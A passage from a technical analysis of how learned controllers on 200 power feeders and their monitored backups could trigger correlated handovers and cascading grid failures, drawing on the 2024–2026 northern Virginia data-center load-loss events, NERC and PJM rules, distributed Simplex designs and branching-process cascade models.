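The standard deviation also depends on how strongly any two feeders' switches are correlated. If $r$ is that correlation,

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r].$$

With 200 feeders, a correlation of only 0.01 triples the variance of the daily count, so a modeler can estimate $r$ by simulating all 200 feeders with the same weather history and comparing that variance with 11.3, its value under independence. Tests on a single network, like Zhang's, give no information about $r$.

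Even a good estimate of $r$ isn't enough to choose a model. In the table, $r$ is about 0.1 for both models, but the beta-factor model produces rare total events and the shared-stress model produces frequent partial ones. The choice has to depend on what causes the controllers to switch. The beta-factor model suits hidden flaws, such as a bad update or a malformed message, that the simulation can't derive from physics. The shared-stress model suits weather and voltage. For voltage, a dynamic simulator needs no random draw, because it already computes the transmission voltage and can feed the same value to every monitor. A simulation can use both models, with a small $\beta$ for software faults and the simulated voltage and weather as shared stress.

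A constant $\rho$ is a simplification. On an ordinary evening, local differences account for most of a feeder's score. But when a fault lowers the voltage across a region, every feeder there has nearly the same reading, and $\rho$ is close to 1 during the dip.

### Two hundred jumps in the same direction

The three models count handovers per day, but the transmission network responds to the number per second. If twelve handovers happen independently, each equally likely at any time of day, the chance that two fall in the same minute is less than 5%. On the hot evening, the 200 handovers in ten minutes averaged 20 a minute.

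If the backup starts from a different command than the learned controller's last one, a handover can change the reactive power support to the network. In this example, each handover removes 0.5 Mvar. The change in transmission voltage is roughly the change in reactive power divided by the network's short-circuit capacity, which measures how well the network resists voltage changes. With a capacity of 2,000 MVA, one handover lowers the voltage by 0.025%, too little for a test of a single handover to reveal a problem. Twelve at once lower it by 0.3%, and 200 at once by 5%. If the voltage was already 1% below nominal, 200 handovers bring it to 6% below, where only half of the backups in the feeder example can keep their last customer within limits.

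The direction of the jumps matters as much as their timing. If each feeder gained or lost 0.5 Mvar at random, 200 simultaneous jumps would typically add up to about 7 Mvar, not 100. But identical learned controllers in the same conditions issue similar commands, and identical backups replace them with similar ones, so the jumps mostly have the same sign. Bumpless transfer, in which the backup starts from the last command in force, therefore protects the power network far more than it protects any one feeder.

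Another remedy is for each monitor to wait a random time before the handover, so that generators and capacitor banks on the transmission network can adjust in between. The wait uses up time that the backup needs. In the earlier example with an inverter backup, which takes effect 11 seconds after the alarm, a random wait of up to two minutes changes the probability of acting in time as follows:

| Voltage drift (points per minute) | No added wait | Random wait of up to two minutes |
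|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73% | 68% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 17% |

Staggering the handovers has little downside in a moderate fault, but there is no time for it in a fast one. Giving feeders different thresholds also fails to spread out the handovers when the fault is fast. If the transmission voltage sags by half a point a minute and the thresholds are spread over two points, the handovers spread over four minutes, but if the voltage falls below all the thresholds in one step, the handovers happen at once.

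### The Virginia data centers

The best measurements of simultaneous switching come from data centers in northern Virginia, where conventional equipment with fixed settings, not learned controllers, made all of the switches. When the grid voltage dips, a data center's UPSs (the battery systems that Weber's PERC1 model represents) start powering its servers, and generators sometimes take over after them. As with the 200 feeders, many units with similar rules respond to the same voltage, and each has a working backup.

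On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent fault. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes how automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried three times from each end to restore it. Each attempt brought the fault back, and because the first attempts at the two ends coincided, the network had six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage in the area to 25% to 40% of nominal. Protection equipment cleared all six correctly.

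Customers' own equipment nevertheless took about 1,500 MW off the grid, all of it data center load. Some of the sites used a scheme that counts voltage dips, typically transferring the load to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeping it there until a person reconnects it. The recorded times show when such a counter reaches its limit:

| Seconds after the first dip | Cause of the dip | Dips in the last 60 seconds |
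|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrester fails | 1 |
| 0.5 | Both ends try to restore the line | 2 |
| 15.9 | End A tries a second time | 3 |
| 21.3 | End B tries a second time | 4 |
| 76.2 | End A tries a third time | 2 |
| 81.7 | End B tries a third time | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours. No minute contained more than four dips, so a counter with a limit of five would not have triggered. A limit of three would not have triggered either if the rounds of attempts to restore the line had been more than a minute apart. NERC recommends that planners consider voltage-sensitive loads when they set up automatic restoration, which would address the timing of those attempts.

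Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate load points at 25 to 30 substations, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each. If each of 60 units switched independently on 6% of days, the chance that all of them would switch on a given day would be about one in $10^{73}$. The voltage dips they shared explain the coincidence much better. The UPS thresholds that vendors report for grid models range from 50% to 90% of nominal voltage, and every dip went below 40%, so differences in threshold could not have kept some sites from switching. Differences in timers could have, because some UPSs wait 0.1 seconds or longer before transferring, and no dip lasted that long.

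The sudden loss of demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz, and it took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

A similar transfer of about 1,500 MW followed on February 17, 2025, according to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The largest so far came at 7:56 AM on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service and data centers drawing 2,970 MW transferred to backup power. The lost load raised the system voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to transfer.

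The two waves sum to 4,069 MW, more than the total of roughly 3,800 MW that PJM and Dominion Energy, the local utility, reported. PJM's load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW. PJM doesn't explain the gap. Some of the first group may have returned before the second left, or other customers' demand may have risen, as it tends to do at that hour and at higher voltage. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW for the same event, which may refer to the first wave only. A modeler who calibrates a simulation to this event should treat the size of the waves as uncertain by a few hundred megawatts. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, within the 30-minute standard, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

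None of the three dependence models reproduces the second wave if the stress comes only from outside. The beta-factor model can make many units switch at once, but it can't make one group's switch cause another's. The shared-stress model could reproduce the second wave if each transfer changed the voltage that the remaining units measure. The first wave followed a fault, which normally lowers the voltage, while the second responded to a voltage that was too high. A simulation whose monitors have only a lower threshold would therefore produce only the first wave.

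### Sensitive settings or uncoordinated ones

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the 2026 event that the data centers are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer, disagrees with that diagnosis for the 2024 event in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary in POWER Magazine. Savalia thinks nobody had coordinated two protection schemes, the dip counter and the line's restoration sequence. Savalia adds that the industry copied reference designs from campus to campus, which made the campuses trip together.

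Each diagnosis seems right for the event it describes. Most of the 2024 loss came at the third dip, when the counter reached its limit, and a different limit or a slower restoration sequence would have prevented that part of the loss. PJM describes the 2026 event as one line failure followed by an immediate loss of 2,970 MW. Coordination with the restoration sequence can't explain or prevent such a loss. The remedy is equipment that stays connected through a normal fault.

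Savalia, whose employer runs data centers, also points out that each transfer succeeds inside the building, because the servers keep running. In cascade-simulation terms, every unit had a coverage close to 1, but the grid lost as much demand as a large city uses. A model that counts only failed fallbacks would have missed this loss.

These events show how closely copies of the same equipment can synchronize, but not how large the effect would be for learned controllers. A data center that transfers to backup removes all of its demand from the grid, whereas a feeder whose backup takes over keeps serving its customers and changes mainly its reactive power. Learned controllers' monitors may also be less synchronized than UPSs, because their scores depend on dozens of local readings as well as the grid voltage. However, a shared gap in training data could make learned controllers switch together.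 UPSs have no equivalent gap, so the 2024 and 2026 events provide no evidence about this risk.

### The regulators' response

PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances, and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. For data centers, regulators have moved faster toward binding rules. In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert listing essential actions for the companies that run the grid. The alert also covers companies with no data center loads yet, and NERC (2026) urges them to act before they receive the first connection request. According to Savalia, the alert asks planners to collect UPS settings, reconnection voltages and ramp rates. A simulation of these transfers needs these as inputs.

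Texas was the first to act on the settings. On July 9, 2026, state regulators approved ERCOT's requirements for large electronic loads to ride through disturbances, and the rules took effect on August 1. Henry reports that a draft white paper from NERC's working group on large loads recommends the rules as a baseline for the rest of the continent.

On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computational loads by December 31, 2026. According to Meier (2026) in *NERC Computational Load Update*, the order also requires revised rules of procedure and a plan for the next steps. Savalia gives the plan's due date as March 1, 2027, while Henry gives it as March 31.

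The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above. In August, Savalia had described draft registration criteria of 20 MW and 60 kV. The threshold matters because small sites that switch at the same time add up. In 2024, roughly 60 load points lost a total of about 1,500 MW, so at most 30 of them can have lost 50 MW or more. But several load points may belong to one facility, so the rule would probably miss a smaller share of the load than this suggests.

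Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC, the federal regulator, in November, ahead of NERC's deadline. PJM said in August that NERC's first set of standards would not include minimum requirements for riding through voltage or frequency disturbances. PJM expects those requirements in 2027. FERC (2026) also notes that NERC anticipates further revisions for large loads that year.

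In September, PJM (2026) proposed its own ride-through rules, which specify the voltage and frequency disturbances that large computational loads must withstand and how quickly their consumption must recover after a fault. Draft rule text from PJM (2026) would apply to existing facilities that grow to 50 MW or more through a modification on or after November 1, 2026. It puts sites that had started a connection study or signed an agreement by then in a separate transition category. For the next several years, a simulation of this region will need at least two populations of data centers, with old and new settings.

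Ride-through rules should make transfers rarer, but they could also lead the units they cover to have similar settings. A data center operator has a reason to disconnect as soon as the rule allows, because every disturbance that reaches the servers is a risk. If many operators set their equipment to ride through only the required minimum, a fault slightly more severe than the rule covers would disconnect them all. A modeler should test disturbances just beyond the required range as well as those inside it.

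### A switch for each unit, with a proof for the group

Ride-through rules limit when a unit may switch. A more ambitious approach is to design the switching so that the whole group stays safe whichever units have switched. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each unit its own monitor and backup, and proves that the group never becomes unsafe if every unit uses them.

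The method describes safety with barrier functions of two kinds. One, $h_i$, depends on unit $i$ alone, and the other, $h_{ij}$, depends on a pair of neighbors. The group is in a recoverable state when all of these functions are non-negative. For two robots that must stay at least $d$ apart, can brake at rate $a$, and are approaching each other at speed $v$ from a distance $D$, the pair function is

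$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{4a(D-d)} - v.$$

It is positive when both robots can still brake in time.

Each monitor switches to the backup when $h_{ij}$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the most that $h_{ij}$ could fall in one control step if both robots acted in the worst possible way. For example, suppose the robots have a closing speed of 3, with the paper's settings of $a=5$, $d=2$ and a step of 0.1 seconds. At a distance of 3.8, $h_{ij}$ is 3 and $\lambda$ is 1.5, so the unverified controllers keep control. At 2.8, $h_{ij}$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1.75, so the monitors switch. Control returns to the unverified controllers only when $h_{ij}$ exceeds $m\lambda$, with $m$ greater than 1, which provides hysteresis.

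The safety condition for a pair of robots limits the sum of their contributions, but each robot's backup computes its braking without access to the other robot's next action. Mehmood and colleagues divide this limit equally between the two robots. If each robot's braking stays within its half, the pair satisfies the condition without exchanging messages. A robot with several neighbors has to stay within its half of the limit for each one.

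In a simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock for 50 seconds, the flocking rules alone let robots come too close several times before the flock settled at around 40 seconds. With the monitors and backups, no pair came too close, and the flock settled at around 18 seconds. Backups controlled the robots for an average of 2.47% of the time. In another test, four robots crossed each other's paths safely. Neither test used a learned controller, though the proof does not depend on which controller is in charge.

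The proof doesn't limit how many units switch at once, and the switching method may even synchronize them. Both robots in a pair compute the same $h_{ij}$ and $\lambda$, and the analysis assumes that all units check at the same moment, so two robots that get too close switch together by design. This is harmless for robots, since it is safer for both to brake than for only one, but for feeders the simultaneous handovers are themselves the disturbance.

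The researchers also tested the method in a two-second simulation of a microgrid with four inverters. The voltages stayed within the limits, but switching between the learned controller and the backup caused sudden changes in voltage. The backup lowered the voltage, the monitor returned control to the learned controller, and the voltage climbed toward the limit again. The test provides little evidence about a utility's feeders, because the voltage could rise 20% or fall 40% from the operating point, compared with 5% either way on a feeder.

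The microgrid also fits the theorem poorly. In the theorem, a unit's motion depends on its own state, as a robot's does, but an inverter's voltage also depends on its neighbors' voltages because the inverters exchange power. Even so, each of the microgrid's safety functions covers a single inverter, with no pair functions, and the functions come from approximate equations. A proof that covers 200 feeders would have to include the physical connection between them, because one feeder's handover disturbs the others through that connection.

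The most serious limitation for the utility is that the constraints cover only single units and pairs. In the reactive power example, two feeders that switch together lower the transmission voltage by 0.05%, so every pair is harmless, but all 200 together lower it by 5%. The safety condition has to cover the combined effect of all feeders.

An engineer could extend the idea by dividing the total allowance equally among the 200 feeders. If the utility can tolerate a 2% drop in transmission voltage, the feeders may remove 40 Mvar of support in total, or 0.2 Mvar each. A handover that removes 0.5 Mvar would exceed its share, so the backup would have to phase in the change while other equipment restores the voltage. The equal split also leaves most of the allowance unused on ordinary days. If only 12 feeders switched, each could safely remove 3.3 Mvar, but without communication none can know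 that the other 188 are not switching.

Several other assumptions would be hard to meet on a grid:

| Assumption in the proof | On the utility's feeders |
|---|---|
| Every unit runs the architecture | A data center on the same transmission network doesn't |
| All units follow the same equations | Feeders differ in length, load and equipment |
| Each unit measures its neighbors' states accurately | All 200 feeders are neighbors through the transmission network, so each needs data from 199 others |
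| The whole group starts in a recoverable state | One feeder that the initial outage pushes out of its region breaks the condition for the group |
| Each backup has an action that satisfies all its shares | Device limits may leave none |

The requirement that all units check simultaneously is less of a problem, since Mehmood and colleagues say the analysis can do without it. They leave units with different equations to future work. As with safety filters, there may be no allowed action, but the theorem assumes the backups choose one. A robot surrounded by several others, for example, may be unable to brake hard enough to satisfy every share.

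A central monitor avoids the splitting. In Mehmood and colleagues' Black-box Simplex design, one monitor can check a planned sequence of commands for the whole group against a model of the whole system. For the utility, such a monitor could approve handovers in an order that keeps the total change in reactive power within 40 Mvar, while letting 12 switching feeders use as much of that limit as they need. It requires an accurate model of the transmission network, which is least likely to be available just after an unexpected line trip. All 200 feeders would also depend on one monitor and one model. An error in either could lead to 200 bad handovers at once, so a simulation should include such an error as a common cause with its own probability.

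## Whether fallbacks limit the size of a cascade

A missed alarm or a rough handover on one feeder matters to the utility mainly because of its effect on other feeders. To measure that effect, a simulation has to model how lines, monitors and backups affect one another after an outage.

### The simulation loop

Cascade models of power grids without learned controllers use a simple loop. *Flipping the Coins* (2026) runs this loop on a standard 118-bus test network with 186 lines and transformers. In each generation, the simulator splits the network into connected islands and balances each one by cutting demand or power output. It then calculates the flows and opens every line whose loading reaches its rating. The run ends when no line opens in a generation.

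The utility's 200 feeders need a longer loop. The modeler applies the initial outage and draws the conditions that all feeders share, such as the heat of the evening. The simulator then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the network for the new flows and voltages, and trip every line or device whose relay has reached its limit.
2. Give each monitor its new readings. For each learned controller that has become dangerous, draw whether and when the detector raises an alarm, with correlated draws across feeders. Draw false alarms for the rest.
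3. Carry out the handovers that are due, and add each one's jump in reactive power to the network.
4. Check whether each feeder on its backup is still in the recoverable region, and whether the backup has enough device range and operator time. Disconnect the customers of any feeder whose backup fails or whose undetected fault trips a relay.
5. If anything changed, return to step 1. If not, move the clock to the next pending alarm, timer or handover. Stop when nothing is pending.

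The clock in step 5 matters because a tap changer that waits 45 seconds does nothing in the generation after the alarm. The stopping rule in *Flipping the Coins* suits a model without timers, but here it would end the run before the backup acts.

Modelers also have to choose whether units trip together or one at a time. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) removes all overloaded lines at once, because tripping identical parallel circuits one by one would impose an arbitrary order without changing the outcome much. The order doesn't matter for the feeders either, as long as every event lowers the transmission voltage, because a lower voltage can only make more feeders switch. But disconnecting a feeder's customers raises the voltage, which may spare the next feeder, so the simulation has to follow the real timers once customers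 start losing supply.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study of conventional overvoltage protection, proves that a cascade loop built on trip thresholds ends after finitely many rounds. With fallback, the loop may never end, because a feeder that returns to learned control can switch to the backup again. The simulation therefore needs a time limit, and the modeler should report a run that reaches the limit as cycling, not as a small cascade.

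### Three runs on the same random events

The modeler should run the loop in three versions. The first has no fallback, so a dangerous learned controller stays in control until a relay trips its feeder. The second has a perfect fallback, in which the backup takes over instantly and always works. The third includes every step above. The fallback's benefit is the difference in losses between the first and third versions. The difference between the second and third is the error from assuming a perfect fallback.

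All three versions must have the same storm and the same faults. Modelers usually try to ensure this by giving each run the same seed, the number that fixes a random number generator's sequence. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why this fails. Suppose feeder 17 raises a false alarm in the third version, and the simulator draws a random number for how long the alarm lasts. The first version makes no such draw, so every later number in the sequence goes to a different event. A number that determines whether a line fails in one run may set the cloud cover in the other.

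Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed $s$ and a fixed name for the event:

$$U_e = g(s, \text{name of event } e).$$

The draw for "feeder 17, detector, first fault" is then the same in every version, however many other draws came before it. The evening's shared stress needs its own name so that all feeders use the same value. A placebo test can expose mistakes by adding a fallback that draws random numbers but changes nothing. The losses should exactly match those of the version without a fallback.

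Matching also saves computing time. If the losses in two versions have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the average difference over $M$ pairs of runs has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{M}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of runs needed tenfold. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports savings of more than tenfold in some applications of a disease simulator. A cascade study may save less, because one extra trip can turn a small event into a large one, and common random numbers can't remove that real difference between runs.

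With matched draws, the modeler can also compare what happens to each feeder. Suppose 30 feeders lose supply without a fallback and 20 with the modeled one. The fallback may have saved ten feeders and harmed none, or saved 25 and caused 15 others to fail through its handovers. In the second case, the utility would gain a lot from smoother handovers. In the vaccine example that Buffalo and colleagues use, protection never leaves a person worse off under the same draw, but a fallback can leave a feeder worse off.

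### A branching model

A branching model reduces the loop to a few averages and shows which of them matter. Start with one failed learned controller. With probability $m$, the detector misses the failure, and the feeder goes on to disturb an average of $a$ others enough to make them fail or switch. Otherwise the backup takes over, and the handover disturbs an average of $b$ others. The propagation rate is therefore

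$$R = m\,a + (1-m)\,b.$$

Each disturbed feeder goes through the same process, so the generations have average sizes of 1, $R$, $R^2$ and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the average total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

Without a fallback, every failure acts like a missed one and $R=a$. With a perfect fallback, $m$ and $b$ are both zero and the cascade stops at its first unit. For a modeled fallback with $m=0.05$ and $a=1.5$, the result depends on how much each handover disturbs the rest:

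| Others disturbed per handover ($b$) | Propagation rate ($R$) | Average units that fail or switch | Average units with a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.03 | No limit | No limit |

If every backup works, only the missed failures in the last column cause anyone to lose power. Data centers take their load off the grid whenever they switch to backup, so the larger count matters for them.

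With these values, $R$ reaches 1 when $b$ is about 0.97. Even a detector that never misses leaves $R=b$, so if each handover disturbs one or more others, better detection can't limit the cascade. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the fallback makes the cascade worse. A handover that disturbs few others makes up for a poor detector. With $b=0.3$, $R$ stays below 1 until the detector misses 58% of failures, compared with about 9% when $b=0.95$.

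The threshold is less abrupt in practice than it looks in the table. If the number of feeders that each feeder disturbs varies randomly around its average, about 19 in 20 cascades still die out by chance at $b=1.0$. The rest would grow forever in an infinite network, but a real network runs out of units. The share $z$ of the network that a large cascade reaches is roughly the solution of $z = 1-e^{-Rz}$. For the utility without a fallback, $R=1.5$ gives 58%, or about 117 of the 200 feeders.

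PJM's figures for the July 2026 event in Virginia offer a rough comparison from conventional equipment. The second wave, 1,099 MW, was 0.37 times the first, 2,970 MW. That ratio is close to the first row of the table, but it isn't an estimate of $R$ for learned controllers. It comes from one event with two generations, and a constant rate of 0.37 would have predicted a third wave of about 400 MW, which PJM did not report.

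### False alarms start cascades of their own

A false alarm begins with a handover, so it leads to an average of $1 + b/(1-R)$ units failing or switching. With $b=0.3$, the 12 false alarms the utility expects on an average day lead to about 18 units failing or switching in all. With $b=0.9$, they lead to about 166, most of the utility's feeders. False alarms don't occur in the simulation without a fallback, so a study that begins every run with a real fault leaves out part of the disruption the fallback causes.

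*Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) describes both routes for conventional control systems. It separates masked failures, which nobody notices, from signalled ones, which take part of the control system out of service. Either kind can weaken the grid by causing unnecessary changes to its configuration, and enough of these changes can cause a blackout even when the electrical equipment has no fault. Needless handovers are changes of this kind.

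### Why handovers do more damage under stress

On calm days $b$ is usually small, since few feeders are near their limits. Sadat and Sahraei-Ardakani (2018), in *Reducing the Risk of Cascading Failures via Transmission Switching*, give the standard approximation for power lines. When line $j$ goes out, the flow on line $i$ becomes

$$f_i + L_{ij}\,f_j,$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the share of $j$'s flow that moves to $i$. If both lines have a rating of 100 MW, both carry 60 MW and the share is one half, line $i$ ends up at 90 MW and survives. If both carry 70 MW, it ends up at 105 MW and may trip. An increase of a sixth in the load has turned a harmless outage into one that spreads.

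A similar calculation works for the feeders. Suppose each monitor switches to the backup when the transmission voltage falls below a threshold, and the thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 5% below nominal with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the earlier example, one handover lowers the voltage by 0.025 points. The average number of further feeders that it tips over their thresholds is

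$$b = 0.025 \times 200 \times \varphi(V+5),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $V$ the voltage deviation in percent. At 2% below nominal, $b$ is 0.02. It rises to 0.27 at 3% and 1.2 at 4%.

The result is a sharp tipping point. If nothing else corrects the voltage, an outage that lowers it to 3.2% below nominal leads to about 17 handovers, while one that lowers it to 3.3% below leads to all 200. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, found evidence of the same pattern in models of conventional grids, where the risk of a cascade rises sharply at a critical level of loading. A modeler who measures $b$ on an ordinary day will therefore get a value that is much too low for an evening when a large cascade is possible.

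### What real outages say about constant rates

Utilities have long records of conventional line outages, but no comparable record exists for learned controllers. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, sorted 10,942 automatic outages over 14 years at one North American utility into 6,687 cascades. They counted outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and 84% of these stopped at the first generation. Each outage led to an average of 0.28 more, with 0.55 in cascades that included a weather-related outage and 0.13 in the others.

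The weather figure probably overstates propagation. A storm can knock down ten lines in an hour without any of them affecting the others, and this method would count the later nine as consequences of the first. The same error could arise on the hot evening, when feeders that switch one after another may all be reacting to the heat. In a simulation, the modeler can separate the two effects by fixing the transmission voltage, so that no feeder can disturb another, and counting the handovers that still occur.

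The records also show that two lines went out together in 8.4% of the initial events of cascades, whereas independent outages would explain at most 0.2%. The lines met at a substation in 55% of these pairs, compared with 2% of pairs drawn at random. A simulation that always starts with one feeder or two random lines will therefore include too few simultaneous outages of connected lines.

A single value of $R$ also misses how cascades change as they grow. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that the number of generations $G$ in the same records fits

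$$P(G=k) = \frac{1}{\zeta(s)\,k^{s}},$$

with $s$ about 3. Here $\zeta(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula implies that the first generation leads to a second in 17% of cascades, the second to a third in 38%, and the third to a fourth in 52%. If the chance stayed at 17%, about one cascade in ten million would reach ten generations. In Dobson's fit, one in 200 does, and during storms about one in 27.

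Part of this rise may come from mixing mild events with severe ones, because the cascades that reach later generations are mostly the severe ones. Fallbacks can create the same mixture. Suppose the detectors share a blind spot, so all of them miss the failure in 5% of events and catch it in the rest. The average miss rate is still 5%, and with $a=1.5$ and $b=0.3$ the formula still gives $R=0.36$. But $R$ is actually 0.3 in 95% of events and 1.5 in the other 5%, where the fallback provides no protection. A modeler should compute $R$ separately for each type of event before averaging.

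Blind spots can also spread along the cascade. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) describes a model with several types of outage. A matrix records how many outages of each type one outage of each type causes on average, and its largest eigenvalue replaces $R$ as the threshold. For fallbacks, the two types are missed failures and handovers. Suppose the detector misses 2% of the feeders that a handover disturbs, but 50% of those that a missed failure disturbs, because the same unusual voltage pattern reaches them. The matrix is

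$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \times 1.5 & 0.5 \times 1.5 \\ 0.02 \times 0.3 & 0.98 \times 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.75 \\ 0.006 & 0.294 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue is 0.76, more than twice the simple estimate. If the detector missed 70% of the second group, the top left entry alone would be 1.05, and missed failures could spread without limit even though handovers are gentle.

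Near the threshold, averages describe cascade sizes poorly. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that in sandpile models, where overloaded nodes pass load to their neighbors, the probability of a cascade of size $n$ falls only as $n^{-3/2}$ at the critical point. The branching model has the same tail at $R=1$, where about 8% of cascades reach 100 units. A few dozen runs could easily include no cascades that large.

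### Studies of control in cascades

No published simulation seems to model many learned controllers, each with its own fallback, on one shared infrastructure. The distributed Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues comes close, but they did not use it to study cascades. The values of $a$ and $b$ for learned controllers are therefore guesses, and the nearest evidence comes from conventional devices.

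In *Interdependent networks*, Morris and Barthelemy (2013) simulated power grids with 500 nodes to study how reliable control devices have to be to limit a cascade. Each line has a random load and a capacity of 1. An overloaded line fails and passes its load to its neighbors. A share $p$ of the lines have a control device, which removes the excess load with probability $q$. A device works only if a chain of other devices connects it to a central computer, so a device that fails can cut off those behind it. Each run starts by removing one random line, and they count the cascade as bounded if more than half the nodes remain connected.

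With perfectly reliable devices, covering about a third of the lines was enough to bound the cascade at any load. Above that share, the protected lines form a connected network that spans the grid. With imperfect devices that each had a direct link to the center, the necessary share was about

$$p^* = 0.33\,q^{-2.4}.$$

At $q=0.9$ this is 42% of the lines. The exponent comes from the number of times each device must act during a cascade, about 2.4 on average, so a device that works 90% of the time works throughout a cascade only 78% of the time. A backup's success rate in one handover likewise overstates its chance of succeeding throughout an evening with several disturbances. The formula does not hold for much less reliable devices, and no number of them can bound the cascade at every load.

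The communication layout mattered as much. With devices on half the lines and $q=0.9$, about 85% of the nodes stayed connected when nearly all devices had direct links to the center, but only 10% did when the devices mostly relayed signals through one another. The model still idealizes fallbacks in one respect, since a successful device removes the excess load without affecting anything else, which makes $b$ zero in the branching model. Its result about fragility would therefore hold even for perfectly smooth handovers.

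Al-Rousan, Wang and Lin (2025), in *Modular Control of Discrete Event System*, use written rules to stop cascades by disconnecting some customers before a line trips. A single controller for the whole grid would have to handle too many combinations, since 186 lines that are each open or closed give about $10^{56}$. They instead give each part of the grid its own controller, which uses data from neighboring substations. They report that the method works in simulations of 30-, 118- and 300-bus networks. Their theory assumes that a controller always acts before the line trips, so it leaves out the delays that determine whether a real handover succeeds. Because the method disconnects customers, a fair comparison has to count them as losses.

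A fallback can make cascades more likely if it replaces a learned controller that was preventing them. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) tested a learned controller in 90 simulated episodes. Cascades occurred in 7.8% of episodes with the controller and 51.1% without any intervention. The controller caused no collapses in the 42 episodes that the grid survived by itself. If a monitor wrongly switched to a do-nothing backup in a random tenth of the 90 episodes, the cascade rate would rise from 7.8% to about 12%. The rate would be higher if false alarms came mostly on stressed grids, where the learned controller matters most.

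A vehicle's backup often creates a disturbance by stopping or slowing the car. *SafetyNet* (2021) simulated a self-driving car with a neural network planner and a rule-based fallback. The fallback cut collisions by 95% but increased passive behavior by 29.5%. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collected public records of stopped autonomous vehicles that blocked traffic and emergency crews. So in vehicle fleets, $b$ is not zero even when the fallback works as designed.

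The value of $b$ also grows with the number of cars already stopped. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) simulated autonomous cars that all lose function at once, and found that traffic stops when the disabled cars form a barrier across the road. On a three-lane road with 100 short sections, where each lane of each section independently holds a stopped car with probability $x$, the chance that some section has all three lanes blocked is about 10% at $x=0.1$ and about 55% at $x=0.2$. In the city grids of *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), the jam behind a blocked road spread to adjacent roads until it filled the whole grid. A simulation has to track where the cars stand, because a constant $b$ would miss these effects.

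### Whether preventing small failures causes large ones

A fallback that limits one cascade might make later ones larger. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010), a survey of communication over power lines, quotes a warning from Carreras and colleagues that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually raise the risk of large ones. They treat a power grid as a system that slowly adjusts itself. Growing demand pushes equipment toward its limits, blackouts occur, and engineers upgrade the parts that failed. Fewer small blackouts therefore lead to fewer upgrades, and the grid runs closer to its limits until something large fails. Newman, Carreras and colleagues studied this idea in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* by simulating a grid that is continually upgraded.

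Later work with a model of this kind supports part of the argument. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020), engineers increase the capacity of lines after a blackout, so frequent blackouts relieve stress. Random surges in demand made blackouts more frequent and smaller on average. The average fell because medium-sized blackouts became more common, while the tail of very large ones stayed the same, so the extra smaller failures did little to prevent the worst ones in that model. Controlling demand made blackouts less frequent for surges of every size.

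*Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) accepts that a grid left to itself drifts toward large blackouts, but finds that proactive maintenance can suppress them. It argues that engineers can upgrade the grid before a failure. However, the survey also quotes Hines and colleagues, who found that large blackouts in the United States did not become rarer between 1984 and 2006 despite efforts to prevent them. That is consistent with the warning but weak evidence for it, because demand and the network also changed over those years.

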